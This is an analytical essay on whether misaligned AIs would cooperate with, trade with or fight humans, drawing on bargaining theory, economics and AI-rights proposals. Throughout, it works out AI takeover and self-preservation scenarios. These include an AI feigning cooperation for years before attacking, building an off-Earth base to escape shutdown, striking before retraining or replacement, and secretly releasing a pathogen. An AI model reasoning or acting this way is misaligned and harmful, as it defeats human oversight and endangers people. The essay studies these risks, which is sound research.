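An AI that cooperates today may be waiting for a better opportunity. In Saklakov's model, the AI's strength doesn't change, so it confronts people immediately or never, but a real AI might grow stronger. Suppose the resource-hungry AI has a 30% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in ten years, with a 20% risk that people shut it down in the meantime. Acting now is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, while waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.68. The AI would behave well for ten years and then attack. For peace to last, B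 also has to exceed the value of a later takeover.

### Leaving the Earth

An AI could also gain independence by moving away from people. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that people debating takeover tend to assume an AI could find resources and security only on Earth. Machines don't need air or mild weather, and most of the energy and matter within reach is beyond Earth. An AI might therefore cooperate with people while it built an industrial base in space.

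At first, the base would depend on Earth for precision parts, specialised tools and replacements. It would gradually make more of these itself, until people could no longer stop it by cutting off supplies or power. Potapov suggests Mars as one possible site, because its ice and carbon dioxide could supply hydrogen, oxygen and carbon, and its rocks contain many other useful materials. He thinks this could become possible over several decades to a century, with much better robots.

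During the early stages, a war would cut the AI off from the factories it needed, so it might become autonomous faster by cooperating. Potapov relates this to each term in Saklakov's model. The chance of shutdown would fall as the AI relied less on Earth. An early confrontation would do the AI more damage than Saklakov's fixed cost suggests, since it would disrupt supply chains and provoke countermeasures. Cooperation would bring higher rewards by keeping those supplies available. Patience, which favours confrontation in Saklakov's model, would also give the AI a reason to protect a slow project.

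This could change a resource-hungry AI's decision considerably. Suppose the space route offered an 80% chance of getting half of what the AI could gain by conquest. If value is proportional to resources, B would be 0.4 instead of 0.01. With the original cost and value of failure, seizing power would then need a 45% chance of success to be the better option, instead of 6%. These numbers are only an illustration, since Potapov's argument is qualitative.

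The case for peace is harder to make once the AI no longer needs the Earth. Potapov doesn't claim that the AI would become benevolent, but he replies that its reasons for conflict would also have weakened, because people could not easily shut it down and the Earth would be a small part of what it could use. But an AI with a broad enough goal would still want the Earth's resources as well as those of space, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued. The project that made peace attractive at first could also make a later takeover safer for the AI, because by then it would have a better chance of winning and a base elsewhere to fall back on if it lost.

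The space route would attract even a patient AI only if it expected to last long enough to use it. An AI that expected people to retrain or replace it within a year would gain little from a fifty-year project, unless it trusted its successor to share its goals. It might also fear that somebody would build a rival superintelligence before the base could defend itself.

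## Would AIs with other goals trade and keep the law, as people do?

An AI could also have a good peaceful option on Earth, which is to earn money and spend it on whatever it wanted. Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, expects most AIs with goals of their own to do this. Strangers rarely share goals, but they can still trade, as when a cook who wants money serves a customer who wants dinner. Instrumental convergence applies to people too, yet most of them seek money and influence through work, trade and law.

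Barnett objects that Dung's argument for human disempowerment "proves too much". If powerful agents naturally tried to take over the world whenever their goals differed from everyone else's, large countries would constantly be trying. Defenders might reply that no person or country has ever been strong enough. But we could pick out a set of people who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take the rest if they acted together. They don't, largely because they have never organised as a group, and AIs might be just as divided.

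This refutes the claim that different goals and the usefulness of power are enough to produce violence. Dung's argument is about an agent that is also strong enough to win, acts as a single unit, and cares nothing for others' freedom or welfare. No country has ever had all these traits, so human history doesn't test his claim.

### A paperclip maximizer with a job

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants nothing except paperclips. If it stole or cheated, people might switch it off, and it would get no more paperclips. If the law let it own property, it could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Without legal rights, an AI can be retrained or deleted whenever its owners like, which Barnett thinks gives it more reason to lie about its goals or escape.

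Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar case in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose all later trades. They accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict.

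Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the idea with Barnett, replies that legal rights only move the line between what an AI may and may not do. An AI that can own property will get more paperclips than one that can't, but it might get even more if it could also start a pandemic. Byrnes imagines an AI whose human business partners are managing their side of a contract badly. The AI expects to double its wealth if they fall ill and die, so it secretly releases a virus, despite a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett answers that a pandemic would cause a recession and a strong backlash while people still controlled most of the physical world.

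That answer assumes people can punish the AI. Legal rights make an AI's best peaceful option more valuable, but they don't prevent it from succeeding at crime.

### Why people keep the law

Barnett thinks that people mostly avoid crime because they rarely gain from it. Cheating spreads when people can gain from it, as it did when students discovered that ChatGPT could write their essays. Byrnes thinks that most people never look for profitable crimes, because they have an innate wish to do what the people they respect would approve of. He estimates that about 1% of people are sociopaths, who lack this wish. The other 99% shame and punish them, even at some sacrifice to themselves, which makes it fairly easy to find honest police officers and judges. If nearly everyone were a sociopath, people would have to guard against the police as well.

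Barnett replies that social behaviour owes more to culture than to instinct. He thinks property and contracts spread because they worked, and that people came to feel bound by them only later. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers some evidence for this. Hunter-gatherers generally expected a successful hunter to hand over his kill, and they ridiculed, shunned or sometimes murdered hunters who refused. Respect for private property is therefore not a human instinct. But Byrnes is talking about an instinct to follow whatever norms one's group has, and a band that punishes a selfish hunter seems a good example of that instinct.

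AIs could pick up human norms from their training and from working among people, and Barnett expects them to. But peace would then depend partly on AIs sharing some human values, whereas the argument from trade was appealing because it seemed to work even for a paperclip maximizer. Barnett acknowledges that some cultural assimilation may be necessary.

People also keep the peace because, as Carlsmith noted, they are roughly equal in strength, and because they need one another. Even the richest person relies on farmers, doctors and guards. AIs might be in a similar position with one another, but it is much less clear whether they would need people.

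### Hamburgers and cat videos

Economists have a standard argument that even a far more capable AI could gain by trading with people. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains it using an example with two goods.

| | Energy to make one hamburger | Energy to make one cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is better at making both videos and hamburgers, but the gains from trade depend on what each side gives up. With the energy for one video, the person could make one hamburger, while the AI could make four. The person gives up less, so has a comparative advantage in videos. Suppose the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers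 per video would leave both better off.

Even if an AI were a million times more efficient than people, both sides could still gain from trade. But the theorem of comparative advantage compares trading only with leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem does not rule out one side doing even better by killing the other and taking their property.

In the example, the AI saves 10 joules by buying the video, but it would gain 10,000 joules by taking the person's energy. Taking the energy is therefore worth a thousand times as much as trading. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, it would do better to try taking the energy whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand. Similarly, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that nobody has to pay people whom they can force to work.

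The result changes if the AI has something to lose. Suppose it already owns a million joules and would forfeit them all if it tried to take the person's energy and failed. It would then need about a 99% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. It would buy the video instead, but almost entirely because of the threatened penalty. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people whose property is already secure, but does very little to protect that property.

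### Wages too low to live on

Gains from trade can also be too small to live on. Suppose the person in the example has no energy and must buy 10,000 joules to make a video. The AI won't pay more than four hamburgers for the video, and it can make those with 20 joules. If energy costs everyone the same, the person would spend 500 times as much as they earned, even though they would still have a comparative advantage in videos. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, not what anyone is paid.

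Barnett agrees. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he considers AI that can replace human workers at every task, and uses a standard model of the economy:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of labour (human and AI together) and K is the amount of capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

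wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because a − 1 is negative, more labour lowers wages unless something else grows too. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by about 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold and b is 0.4, wages don't change. But investment can't produce more land. If land also matters, so that b is only 0.3, wages fall by about 37% even though capital grows as much as labour.

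Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it might for many years. Eventually, though, technology will approach physical limits while land and energy remain scarce. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what workers need to survive, because workers would starve and the survivors' wages would rise. AI removes this floor because it can keep working for the price of its electricity. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

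Barnett doesn't expect people to starve. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people could live very well on investments, rent and government payments. In Qatar, for example, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, and citizens receive pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Barnett and his colleagues calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average.

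Qatar's citizens, however, also control its government, police and army. If AIs did all the work, they would do the work of soldiers and police officers too, and people would keep their pensions only as long as the AIs respected the law. (Whether it would be bad for AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth peacefully is a separate question.)

### Would AIs fear being next?

Barnett and Mechanize's chief of staff, Assadi, think that AIs would protect human property to keep their own property safe. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this argument does not depend on AIs wanting to hire people.

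Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all of it, and would easily win a war if the Alaskans resisted. Some Americans would object out of sympathy, but Assadi thinks the main obstacle is that everybody else would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks seized Russia's factories and farm produce, industrial output fell by about 80%, although the civil war and the damage from the First World War must also have contributed.

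In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), host Daniel Filan objects that Alaskans do useful work and have a lot in common with other Americans. The Bolsheviks ruined production by robbing the people who produced things. Robbing humans would not have this effect if they no longer produced anything, and AIs could agree to protect the property of everyone who was still useful.

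Assadi asks Filan to imagine three kinds of AI, with A the least capable and C the most. The A systems are useful today, but progress will probably make them obsolete, and they will then own property without working, just like humans. They would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that owners who don't work may be robbed. Barnett also argues that fear of becoming obsolete would stop AIs from getting together to change the law, while ordinary law enforcement would keep an individual AI from stealing.

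This requires that AI keep improving after it has replaced human workers, and that older systems care what happens to their property afterwards and can't simply be upgraded. Assadi replies that if AIs can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps people can be too. Filan thinks AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can record their training and inspect every artificial neuron. An AI might also be happy to hand everything to a more capable successor with the same goal, in which case it would not fear obsolescence.

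Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could protect one another's property but not humans'. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they offer the analogy of a farmer whose neighbours don't expect him to rob them just because he takes eggs from his hens. They add that AIs may be able to examine one another's minds or redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, so an AI would not need to judge another's honesty by how it treats humans.

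Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well, since neural networks are hard to understand even when their internals can be examined. He also doubts that the obvious division would be between AIs and humans. If many kinds of AI had joined the economy gradually, they would work in companies alongside people, and some would have more in common with their human partners than with other AIs. Denying all AIs legal rights would give them a common cause against humans, and he notes that slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people.

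Suppose AIs value each unit of wealth equally and would keep their own wealth safely if they left people alone. In this simple model, fear of later losing everything would deter them from taking people's wealth only if the extra risk were larger than people's share of the world's wealth. If people own 1%, taking it raises the AIs' share from 99% to 100%, so an extra risk of just over 1% would be enough to deter them. If people own 90%, taking it would increase the AIs' wealth tenfold, so the extra risk would have to be over 90%.

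The argument that AIs would trade and keep the law is weakest when AIs have taken over most of the work but people still own most of the property. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They predict that this arrangement would not last, but not how the human residents would end it. Barnett expects AIs to become much richer than people by lawful means. Human property would then be less tempting, so people might be safer owning a small part of a huge economy than nearly all of it.

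None of this restrains a single AI that is far ahead of everyone else, because it has nobody to fear. Assadi accepts this, and gives a 5–10% chance to the runaway software progress that could produce such an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI would come to dominate.

### Retired people, colonies and bees

Barnett compares future humans to retired people and small countries, which stronger groups could rob but usually don't. These examples show that people can keep their property for decades without working or being able to defend it. But they don't show that the value of stable law is enough to protect people, because the retired also vote, have children who love them, and live among people who expect to grow old. Assadi concedes that norms about old people are peculiar to humans and does not want to rely too much on them.

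In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson used a version of the comparison without the family ties. He likened living among far more capable robots to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer there and mainly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect a foreigner's property. But a country has a reason not to rob its foreign retirees, because it would attract no more of them, and AIs would lack that reason because there is no other humanity to attract.

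Small countries often have allies, and conquering them can destroy much of what makes them valuable. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that most of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, and that an invader's leaders would have to persuade their own public to support the invasion. But an AI that wanted land or sunlight would not need the inhabitants' skills.

Companies may be a better comparison than people, because many pursue profit with little concern for others, yet laws still lead them to do useful work. Byrnes replies that companies have also lobbied for weaker rules and hidden the dangers of cigarettes and leaded petrol. The people who run companies also need clean air and a habitable planet, which AIs would not.

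Pessimists more often compare people to animals. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos. The researcher Katja Grace answers a similar comparison with ants by arguing that the main reason we don't trade with ants is that we can't talk to them. If we could, we might hire them to clean pipes. AIs could talk to people, so they could make agreements with us that humans and dodos could not. But people's ability to negotiate would not make their land less useful to AIs.

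Neanderthals might be a closer case, but they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, and researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed. We know far more about colonised peoples, who could bargain and often did. Assadi points out that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal families, for instance, kept their lands throughout British rule. He considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total dispossession serving the conquerors' interests. Its people had been cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years and had no central authority that could negotiate with the British. The British killed many of them in a short war and removed most of the survivors.

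Assadi infers that the danger is greatest when a weaker society suddenly meets a separate and much stronger one, and that AIs which join human society gradually would be safer. This is less reassuring given the history of the Cherokee, who had signed treaties with the United States and adopted its farming methods, but whom Andrew Jackson's government still forced off their land. Assadi calls this a mistake even for the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust treaties and later wars cost more. But the settlers who wanted Cherokee land gained from taking it, while the whole country paid for those wars. AIs could make the same mistake if the ones that profited from robbing humans were not the ones that suffered from weaker property rights.

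Other examples from biology are more peaceful. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating the monkeys' young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Divers swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and most people never think about plankton. Barnett similarly says that modern people have no reason to attack hunter-gatherers, because hunter-gatherers almost never get in their way.

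This is a good reply to the fear that AIs would attack people to stop them from interfering. It is less convincing as a reply to the fear that AIs would take people's resources, because farmers and loggers have often taken hunter-gatherers' land without feeling threatened by them. We also can't estimate the danger from AI by counting pairs of species that live together peacefully, because that count leaves out the species that didn't survive. Where peace lasts, it often depends on what the stronger side needs. People protect bees, for example, partly because they have no cheaper way to pollinate many crops.

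## What could make bargaining between humans and AIs fail?

War destroys things that both sides want, so if two enemies could foresee how a war would end, they would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Barnett, who expects AIs with goals different from ours to trade and obey the law, therefore argues that AIs whose goals conflicted with ours would probably negotiate a settlement. But people have fought many wars that left both sides worse off than a deal would have. Research on why they did so suggests several ways humans and AIs might fail to reach a deal. It also helps show how little people might get from a successful one.

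### Why a deal usually exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets out a bargaining model that political scientists still use. Two sides dispute some resources, and they can either agree to split them or fight. If they fight, the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses from the war.

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100. In a war, the AI would win everything with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. The AI can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and humans can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 is therefore better than war for both. The range is 20 wide because war would destroy 20 in total.

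An AI's decision to fight depends on its best peaceful option, which people can improve in this model. If people offer the AI 50, it has a good reason to attack, so people have a good reason to offer 65 instead. To explain a war between rational enemies, we have to explain why they didn't find a split that both preferred to war.

Bargaining between humans and AIs could fail because they can't divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that this happens often, because people can add money to a deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

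Bargaining could also fail if the AI has a taste for gambling, which Fearon's result rules out by assumption. Suppose the AI places little value on any share short of nearly everything. If it values a fraction x of the pot at x², for example, half the pot is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. If its losses from war equal a tenth of the value it places on the whole pot, it will now refuse any share below about 77. People will still give up as much as 80, so a narrow range of deals remains possible. If the AI's losses from war were half as large, it would demand at least 81 and there would be no deal.

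Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human abilities. He leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting people. He argues that three causes of war are especially likely to affect humans and AIs. The two sides may disagree about who would win, their relative power may change quickly, and they may lack shared conventions for keeping a war limited.

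The model treats each side as a single player, although neither humans nor AIs have a common government. Goldstein thinks AIs could learn to act together, perhaps by first going on strike at the companies that use them, then pooling money and protecting one another. They could also fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars. Barnett doubts that such a war would divide neatly between humans and AIs.

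### When both sides expect to win

Suppose the AI believes it has a 90% chance of winning, while people believe they have a 50% chance. With the same pot and costs as before, the AI will demand at least 80 and people will demand at least 40, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. In general, a deal is impossible when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% by more than the war's total cost as a share of the pot. Here the estimates add up to 140%, which is 40 points over, and the war's total cost is 20% of the pot.

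Fearon points out that ignorance alone doesn't explain such a disagreement, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can simply believe the other. Proving one's strength can also use it up. An AI might prove that it can break into a power grid by breaking into one, but engineers would then repair the flaw.

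Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe with AIs. Tests of AI systems often produce a score on a set of questions, which nobody knows how to convert into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AIs have never fought each other, and some human weapons, such as germs, would be useless against software. Goldstein also fears that many people will think of AIs as permanently docile and so be certain of winning. In the example, such people would demand 90, but the AI would not accept less than 60.

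Barnett replies that people are already irrational, yet most of them are not living in a war zone at any given time. He sees no reason to expect more wars if a more rational side replaces one of two irrational ones. But governments have long experience of one another's armies, and they would have none of fighting AIs. Goldstein also admits that two sides can agree about a war that is hard to predict, since both might put the odds of winning at 50%. He therefore adds that humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This is less likely if the AIs have learned to reason from human writing.

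Humans and an AI should disagree less about their relative bargaining power if the AI becomes overwhelmingly strong, because it could then reveal some of its capabilities without losing its advantage. That would show people how weak their position was.

### When one side is getting stronger

Two sides that agree on each side's odds of winning may still fight if those odds are about to change. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides want a deal but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later.

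Suppose today's pot is 100, but technology will create a future pot of 1,000. The AI would win a war today with probability 0.7, and the winner would take both pots. Each side would lose 10 from the fighting itself. If humans and the AI keep the peace for now, the AI will grow stronger. It could then win with probability 0.95 and would lose only 2 from the fighting.

| What humans can expect | From today's pot | From the future pot | Cost of war | Total |
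|---|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 300 | 10 | 320 |
| The best possible peace | 100 | 52 | 0 | 152 |

People would later get at most 52 because the AI would be stronger by then. It could expect 0.95 × 1,000 − 2 = 948 from war, so it would not settle for less. Even if the AI gave people all of today's pot, they would end up with only 152 in total. They may therefore strike first, for example by trying to shut down every copy of the AI. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to strike even earlier.

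War is still wasteful here. If people got 330 of the 1,100 total and the AI got 770, both would do better than by fighting now, since the AI can expect only 760 from war. But at least 230 of the people's share would have to come from the future pot, and by then the AI could get more by breaking its promise. The AI may sincerely want the deal today and still be unable to make a promise people can believe. Fearon stresses that the weakening side may go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

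Whether a deal is possible depends heavily on the size of the future pot. If it were also 100, people could expect 50 from war and as much as 107 from peace, so the AI could offer them enough from what it has today to prevent war. With the other numbers unchanged, war becomes the better choice for people once the future pot is larger than about 328. This kind of deal would therefore be hard to make just before a period of explosive growth.

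A long future has the same effect as a large one. In Fearon's own version, the two sides divide a pot of 1 in every period forever. The rising side's chance of winning goes up from p₁ to p₂ after the first period, c is the other side's cost of war, and γ is again the discount rate. The declining side attacks at once if

γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)².

If γ is 0.9, the rise is from 0.7 to 0.95 and the cost is 0.4, then the left side of the inequality is 0.155 and the right side is 0.004. The declining party therefore attacks, even though the total to be divided never grows.

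Historians have blamed this mechanism for several wars, including the First World War, which German leaders risked partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Goldstein thinks AIs could gain power much faster than any country has. Developers can predictably improve AI systems with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up progress by improving themselves. Sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, because the two sides may be able to adjust their deal as they go if the shift is gradual.

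The rising side can sometimes prevent war by giving up some of its future strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and Fearon suggests that this made preventive attacks less tempting. In the example, if a reliable limit kept the AI's later chance of winning to 0.75, people could get as much as 352 from peace, more than the 320 they expect from war. For this reason, Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities.

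But the cap would be hard to negotiate, because it is a bargain over power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes easier to defeat, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground, where whoever gets the hill can use it to take more. Powell (2006) argues that preventive wars, surprise attacks and such disputes all come from the same basic mechanism.

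The AI can also be the declining side, for example if its developer plans to replace it next year. It may have a poor chance of escaping human control now, but none later. People could reduce the pressure to act now by making replacement less terrible for the AI, for instance by promising to store it instead of deleting it, but this would work only if the AI believed them.

### Where would the fighting stop?

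Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would go once it had begun. Countries at war often hold back. They may spare cities, keep out of neighbouring countries or refuse to use poison gas, each because it expects the other to do the same. Goldstein illustrates the choice with these payoffs:

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs fight a limited war** | 0.4 each | AIs 0, humans 0.3 |
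| **AIs fight a total war** | AIs 0.3, humans 0 | 0.1 each |

Each side does best if both hold back and worst if it alone holds back. With these numbers, each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out to everyone. Asked to pick the same positive number as a stranger without talking, people tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share few focal points. AIs may have no civilians for us to spare in return for sparing ours, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. He suggests creating focal points, for example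 by giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers.

Fearon is less worried about stag hunts, where both sides want the same outcome and only need to coordinate. He thinks a small number of states should be able to do that by talking. Humans and AIs could talk too, and could agree on a line even if it had no precedent. Stag hunts therefore seem a weaker cause of failure than the other two, unless a war moved too fast for the two sides to negotiate.

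None of these causes makes war certain. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, the conditions identified in *Rationalist Explanations for War* are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Barnett accepts that negotiation could fail. If AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction at about 5%.

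### How little a deal might bring

Avoiding war doesn't guarantee people a good outcome. Suppose the pot is 100, the AI has a 99% chance of winning, and war would cost it only 0.5. It can expect 98.5 from fighting, so people can secure at most 1.5. In general,

the most humans can secure = humans' chance of winning × the pot + the AI's cost of war.

Both terms shrink as the AI gets stronger. People should also expect less than 1.5, which is the most they could get. If the harm they suffered in a war would exceed 1, they would do better to accept almost nothing than to fight, and an AI that bargained hard could exploit this.

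Whether 1.5% would be enough depends on what is being divided. If it is the Earth's present resources, people would be in serious trouble. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, with about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take around 4% of the world's land, and farming now uses 44% of the habitable land. Better technology could eventually feed people from a much smaller area, but they would need food before it was developed.

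If the resources being divided include other galaxies, even a tiny share could make everyone rich. Barnett has argued that people might still be well off with a very small fraction of everything. *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that could almost certainly take over but, to avoid the risk of failure, demands 99.9% of the reachable universe and offers people the rest. Accepting would be far better for people than a war they would probably lose, although needing such a deal would mean that alignment had already failed catastrophically.

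Bargaining could fail because people need their share of resources early and on Earth. An AI that wants to expand through space may value the Earth's energy and metals most at the start, when it can use them to build the machines that gather everything else. It would lose little by promising people galaxies that it will reach in a billion years, but that promise wouldn't keep them alive until then. For people to survive, the AI would have to give up some of the resources it wants most urgently, unless it could start its expansion just as easily from the asteroids.

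People could try to get a better deal by making war more damaging to the AI. If they could credibly threaten to destroy something worth 10 to the AI, the most they could secure in the example would rise from 1.5 to 11.5. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since losing those chips would hurt AIs more than people. But the threat would work only while the AI needed the chips and could not disable the system first. The system could also go off by accident.

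### Contracts for AIs

Peace also becomes more attractive when both sides gain more from it. To increase these gains, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start from a situation in which striking first gives a large advantage.

Fearon illustrates the same problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

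Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs for humans and AIs under current law. An "attack" by humans includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as they stay in the same order.

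The order follows from the assumptions that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some resources, and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company loses money whenever its AI pursues the AI's own goals, so the company will want to retrain or replace it, and the law will support the company. Threatening to punish AIs for bad behaviour would not help, because they already expect to lose everything.

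Fearon gives a reason to doubt that things would be this bad. A first-strike advantage rules out every stable deal only if it is larger than the combined costs of war. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.85 if it struck first and 0.55 if humans did, and war would again cost each side 10 out of 100. The AI would then need at least 75 to keep the peace and humans would need at least 35, which adds up to more than the 100 available. If the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65, they would need only 65 and 25, so a deal would be possible. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, European leaders, who greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, did not think it made war unavoidable. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit humans and AIs better, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

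#### Why protection from harm is not enough

A simpler reform would be to forbid people to delete AIs or change their goals. Owners could still make them work all day. Salib and Goldstein suppose that if humans exploit AIs under this law and the AIs obey, the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Neither side would gain by changing course, since the AIs would get only 1,000 by rebelling and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

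This peace is fragile because the protection works by moving value from humans to AIs, and there may not be enough to move. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount of protection would satisfy both sides. Humans would have to hand over more than 1,000 to stop a rebellion, which would leave them with less than 2,999, when they could get 3,000 by not exploiting the AIs at all.

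AIs would also have good reason to doubt that the protection would last. The more it gave AIs, the more people would gain by repealing it. If people expected AIs to become stronger, they might want to attack while they still could, as in the earlier example of a growing AI.

#### Why trade might work

Humans and AIs could both gain from contracts. For example, a company might give an AI some computing time to use as it likes, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. Courts could enforce bargains like this one, but not a single contract in which humans and AIs promised never to destroy each other, because the side harmed by a breach might not survive to sue.

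The other rights support this one. Without property rights, an AI's owner could take whatever it earned. Without the right to sue for damages, people could threaten to wreck an AI unless it accepted their terms.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. Each side would now rather trade than attack unless it fears that the other will attack, so the gunslingers' problem becomes a stag hunt.

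Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about people, who had similar needs and depended on one another's work, so they offer only modest support for the idea that trade would reduce violence between humans and AIs.

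Salib and Goldstein's model also makes peace look more attractive by ignoring discounting. They say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But if each trade counts for only 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth no more than 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking remains better. Since people and AIs could make thousands of trades a day, it is more useful to compare the yearly gains from trade with the value of everything people own. An AI that values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's would value endless trade at 20 times its yearly gain. It would prefer a safe attack if everything people owned was worth more to it than 20 years of gains at full value.

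The model's rules also understate what an AI could gain by attacking. In the model, an attacker gets 5,000 and the game ends. A real AI could trade for ten years, keep its profits, attack, and then continue producing with the land and power stations it had captured. To deter an attack, trade with people would have to be worth more to the AI than all of this. It may well be while AIs still need human workers, but whether they always will depends partly on which resources they lack. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people to maintain its computers and paying them in energy. An AI short of energy would have a strong reason to let its workers starve, because keeping them alive would use energy it needed.

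#### Would rights make AIs more dangerous?

The most obvious objection is that an AI with a bank account could buy weapons, influence or better hardware. Giving an AI rights might remove whatever chance people had of defeating it.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for weak AIs, which people can control anyway, or for overwhelmingly strong ones, which would ignore them. For AIs in between, they argue that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. This reply depends on their first table being right. If people and AIs without rights would often avoid war, as Fearon's remarks about 1914 suggest, then making the AIs richer could increase the danger.

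Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to keep records of how they used their computing power and could not improve themselves without human oversight. They would have no right to privacy or to unlimited copying, since they might use privacy to hide new abilities and could quickly outnumber people. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or its licence to trade, which is a penalty only for an AI that has something to lose. These duties would limit shifts in power only if people could enforce them against AIs that were becoming richer and more capable.

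Their arguments about timing are in tension. They want governments to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because giving up the chance to exploit weak AIs would show that people were serious about cooperating. They also say that if AIs did something terrifying, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. Both claims are plausible, but an AI could read the second one too, and the easier the rights are to take back, the less they can reassure it.

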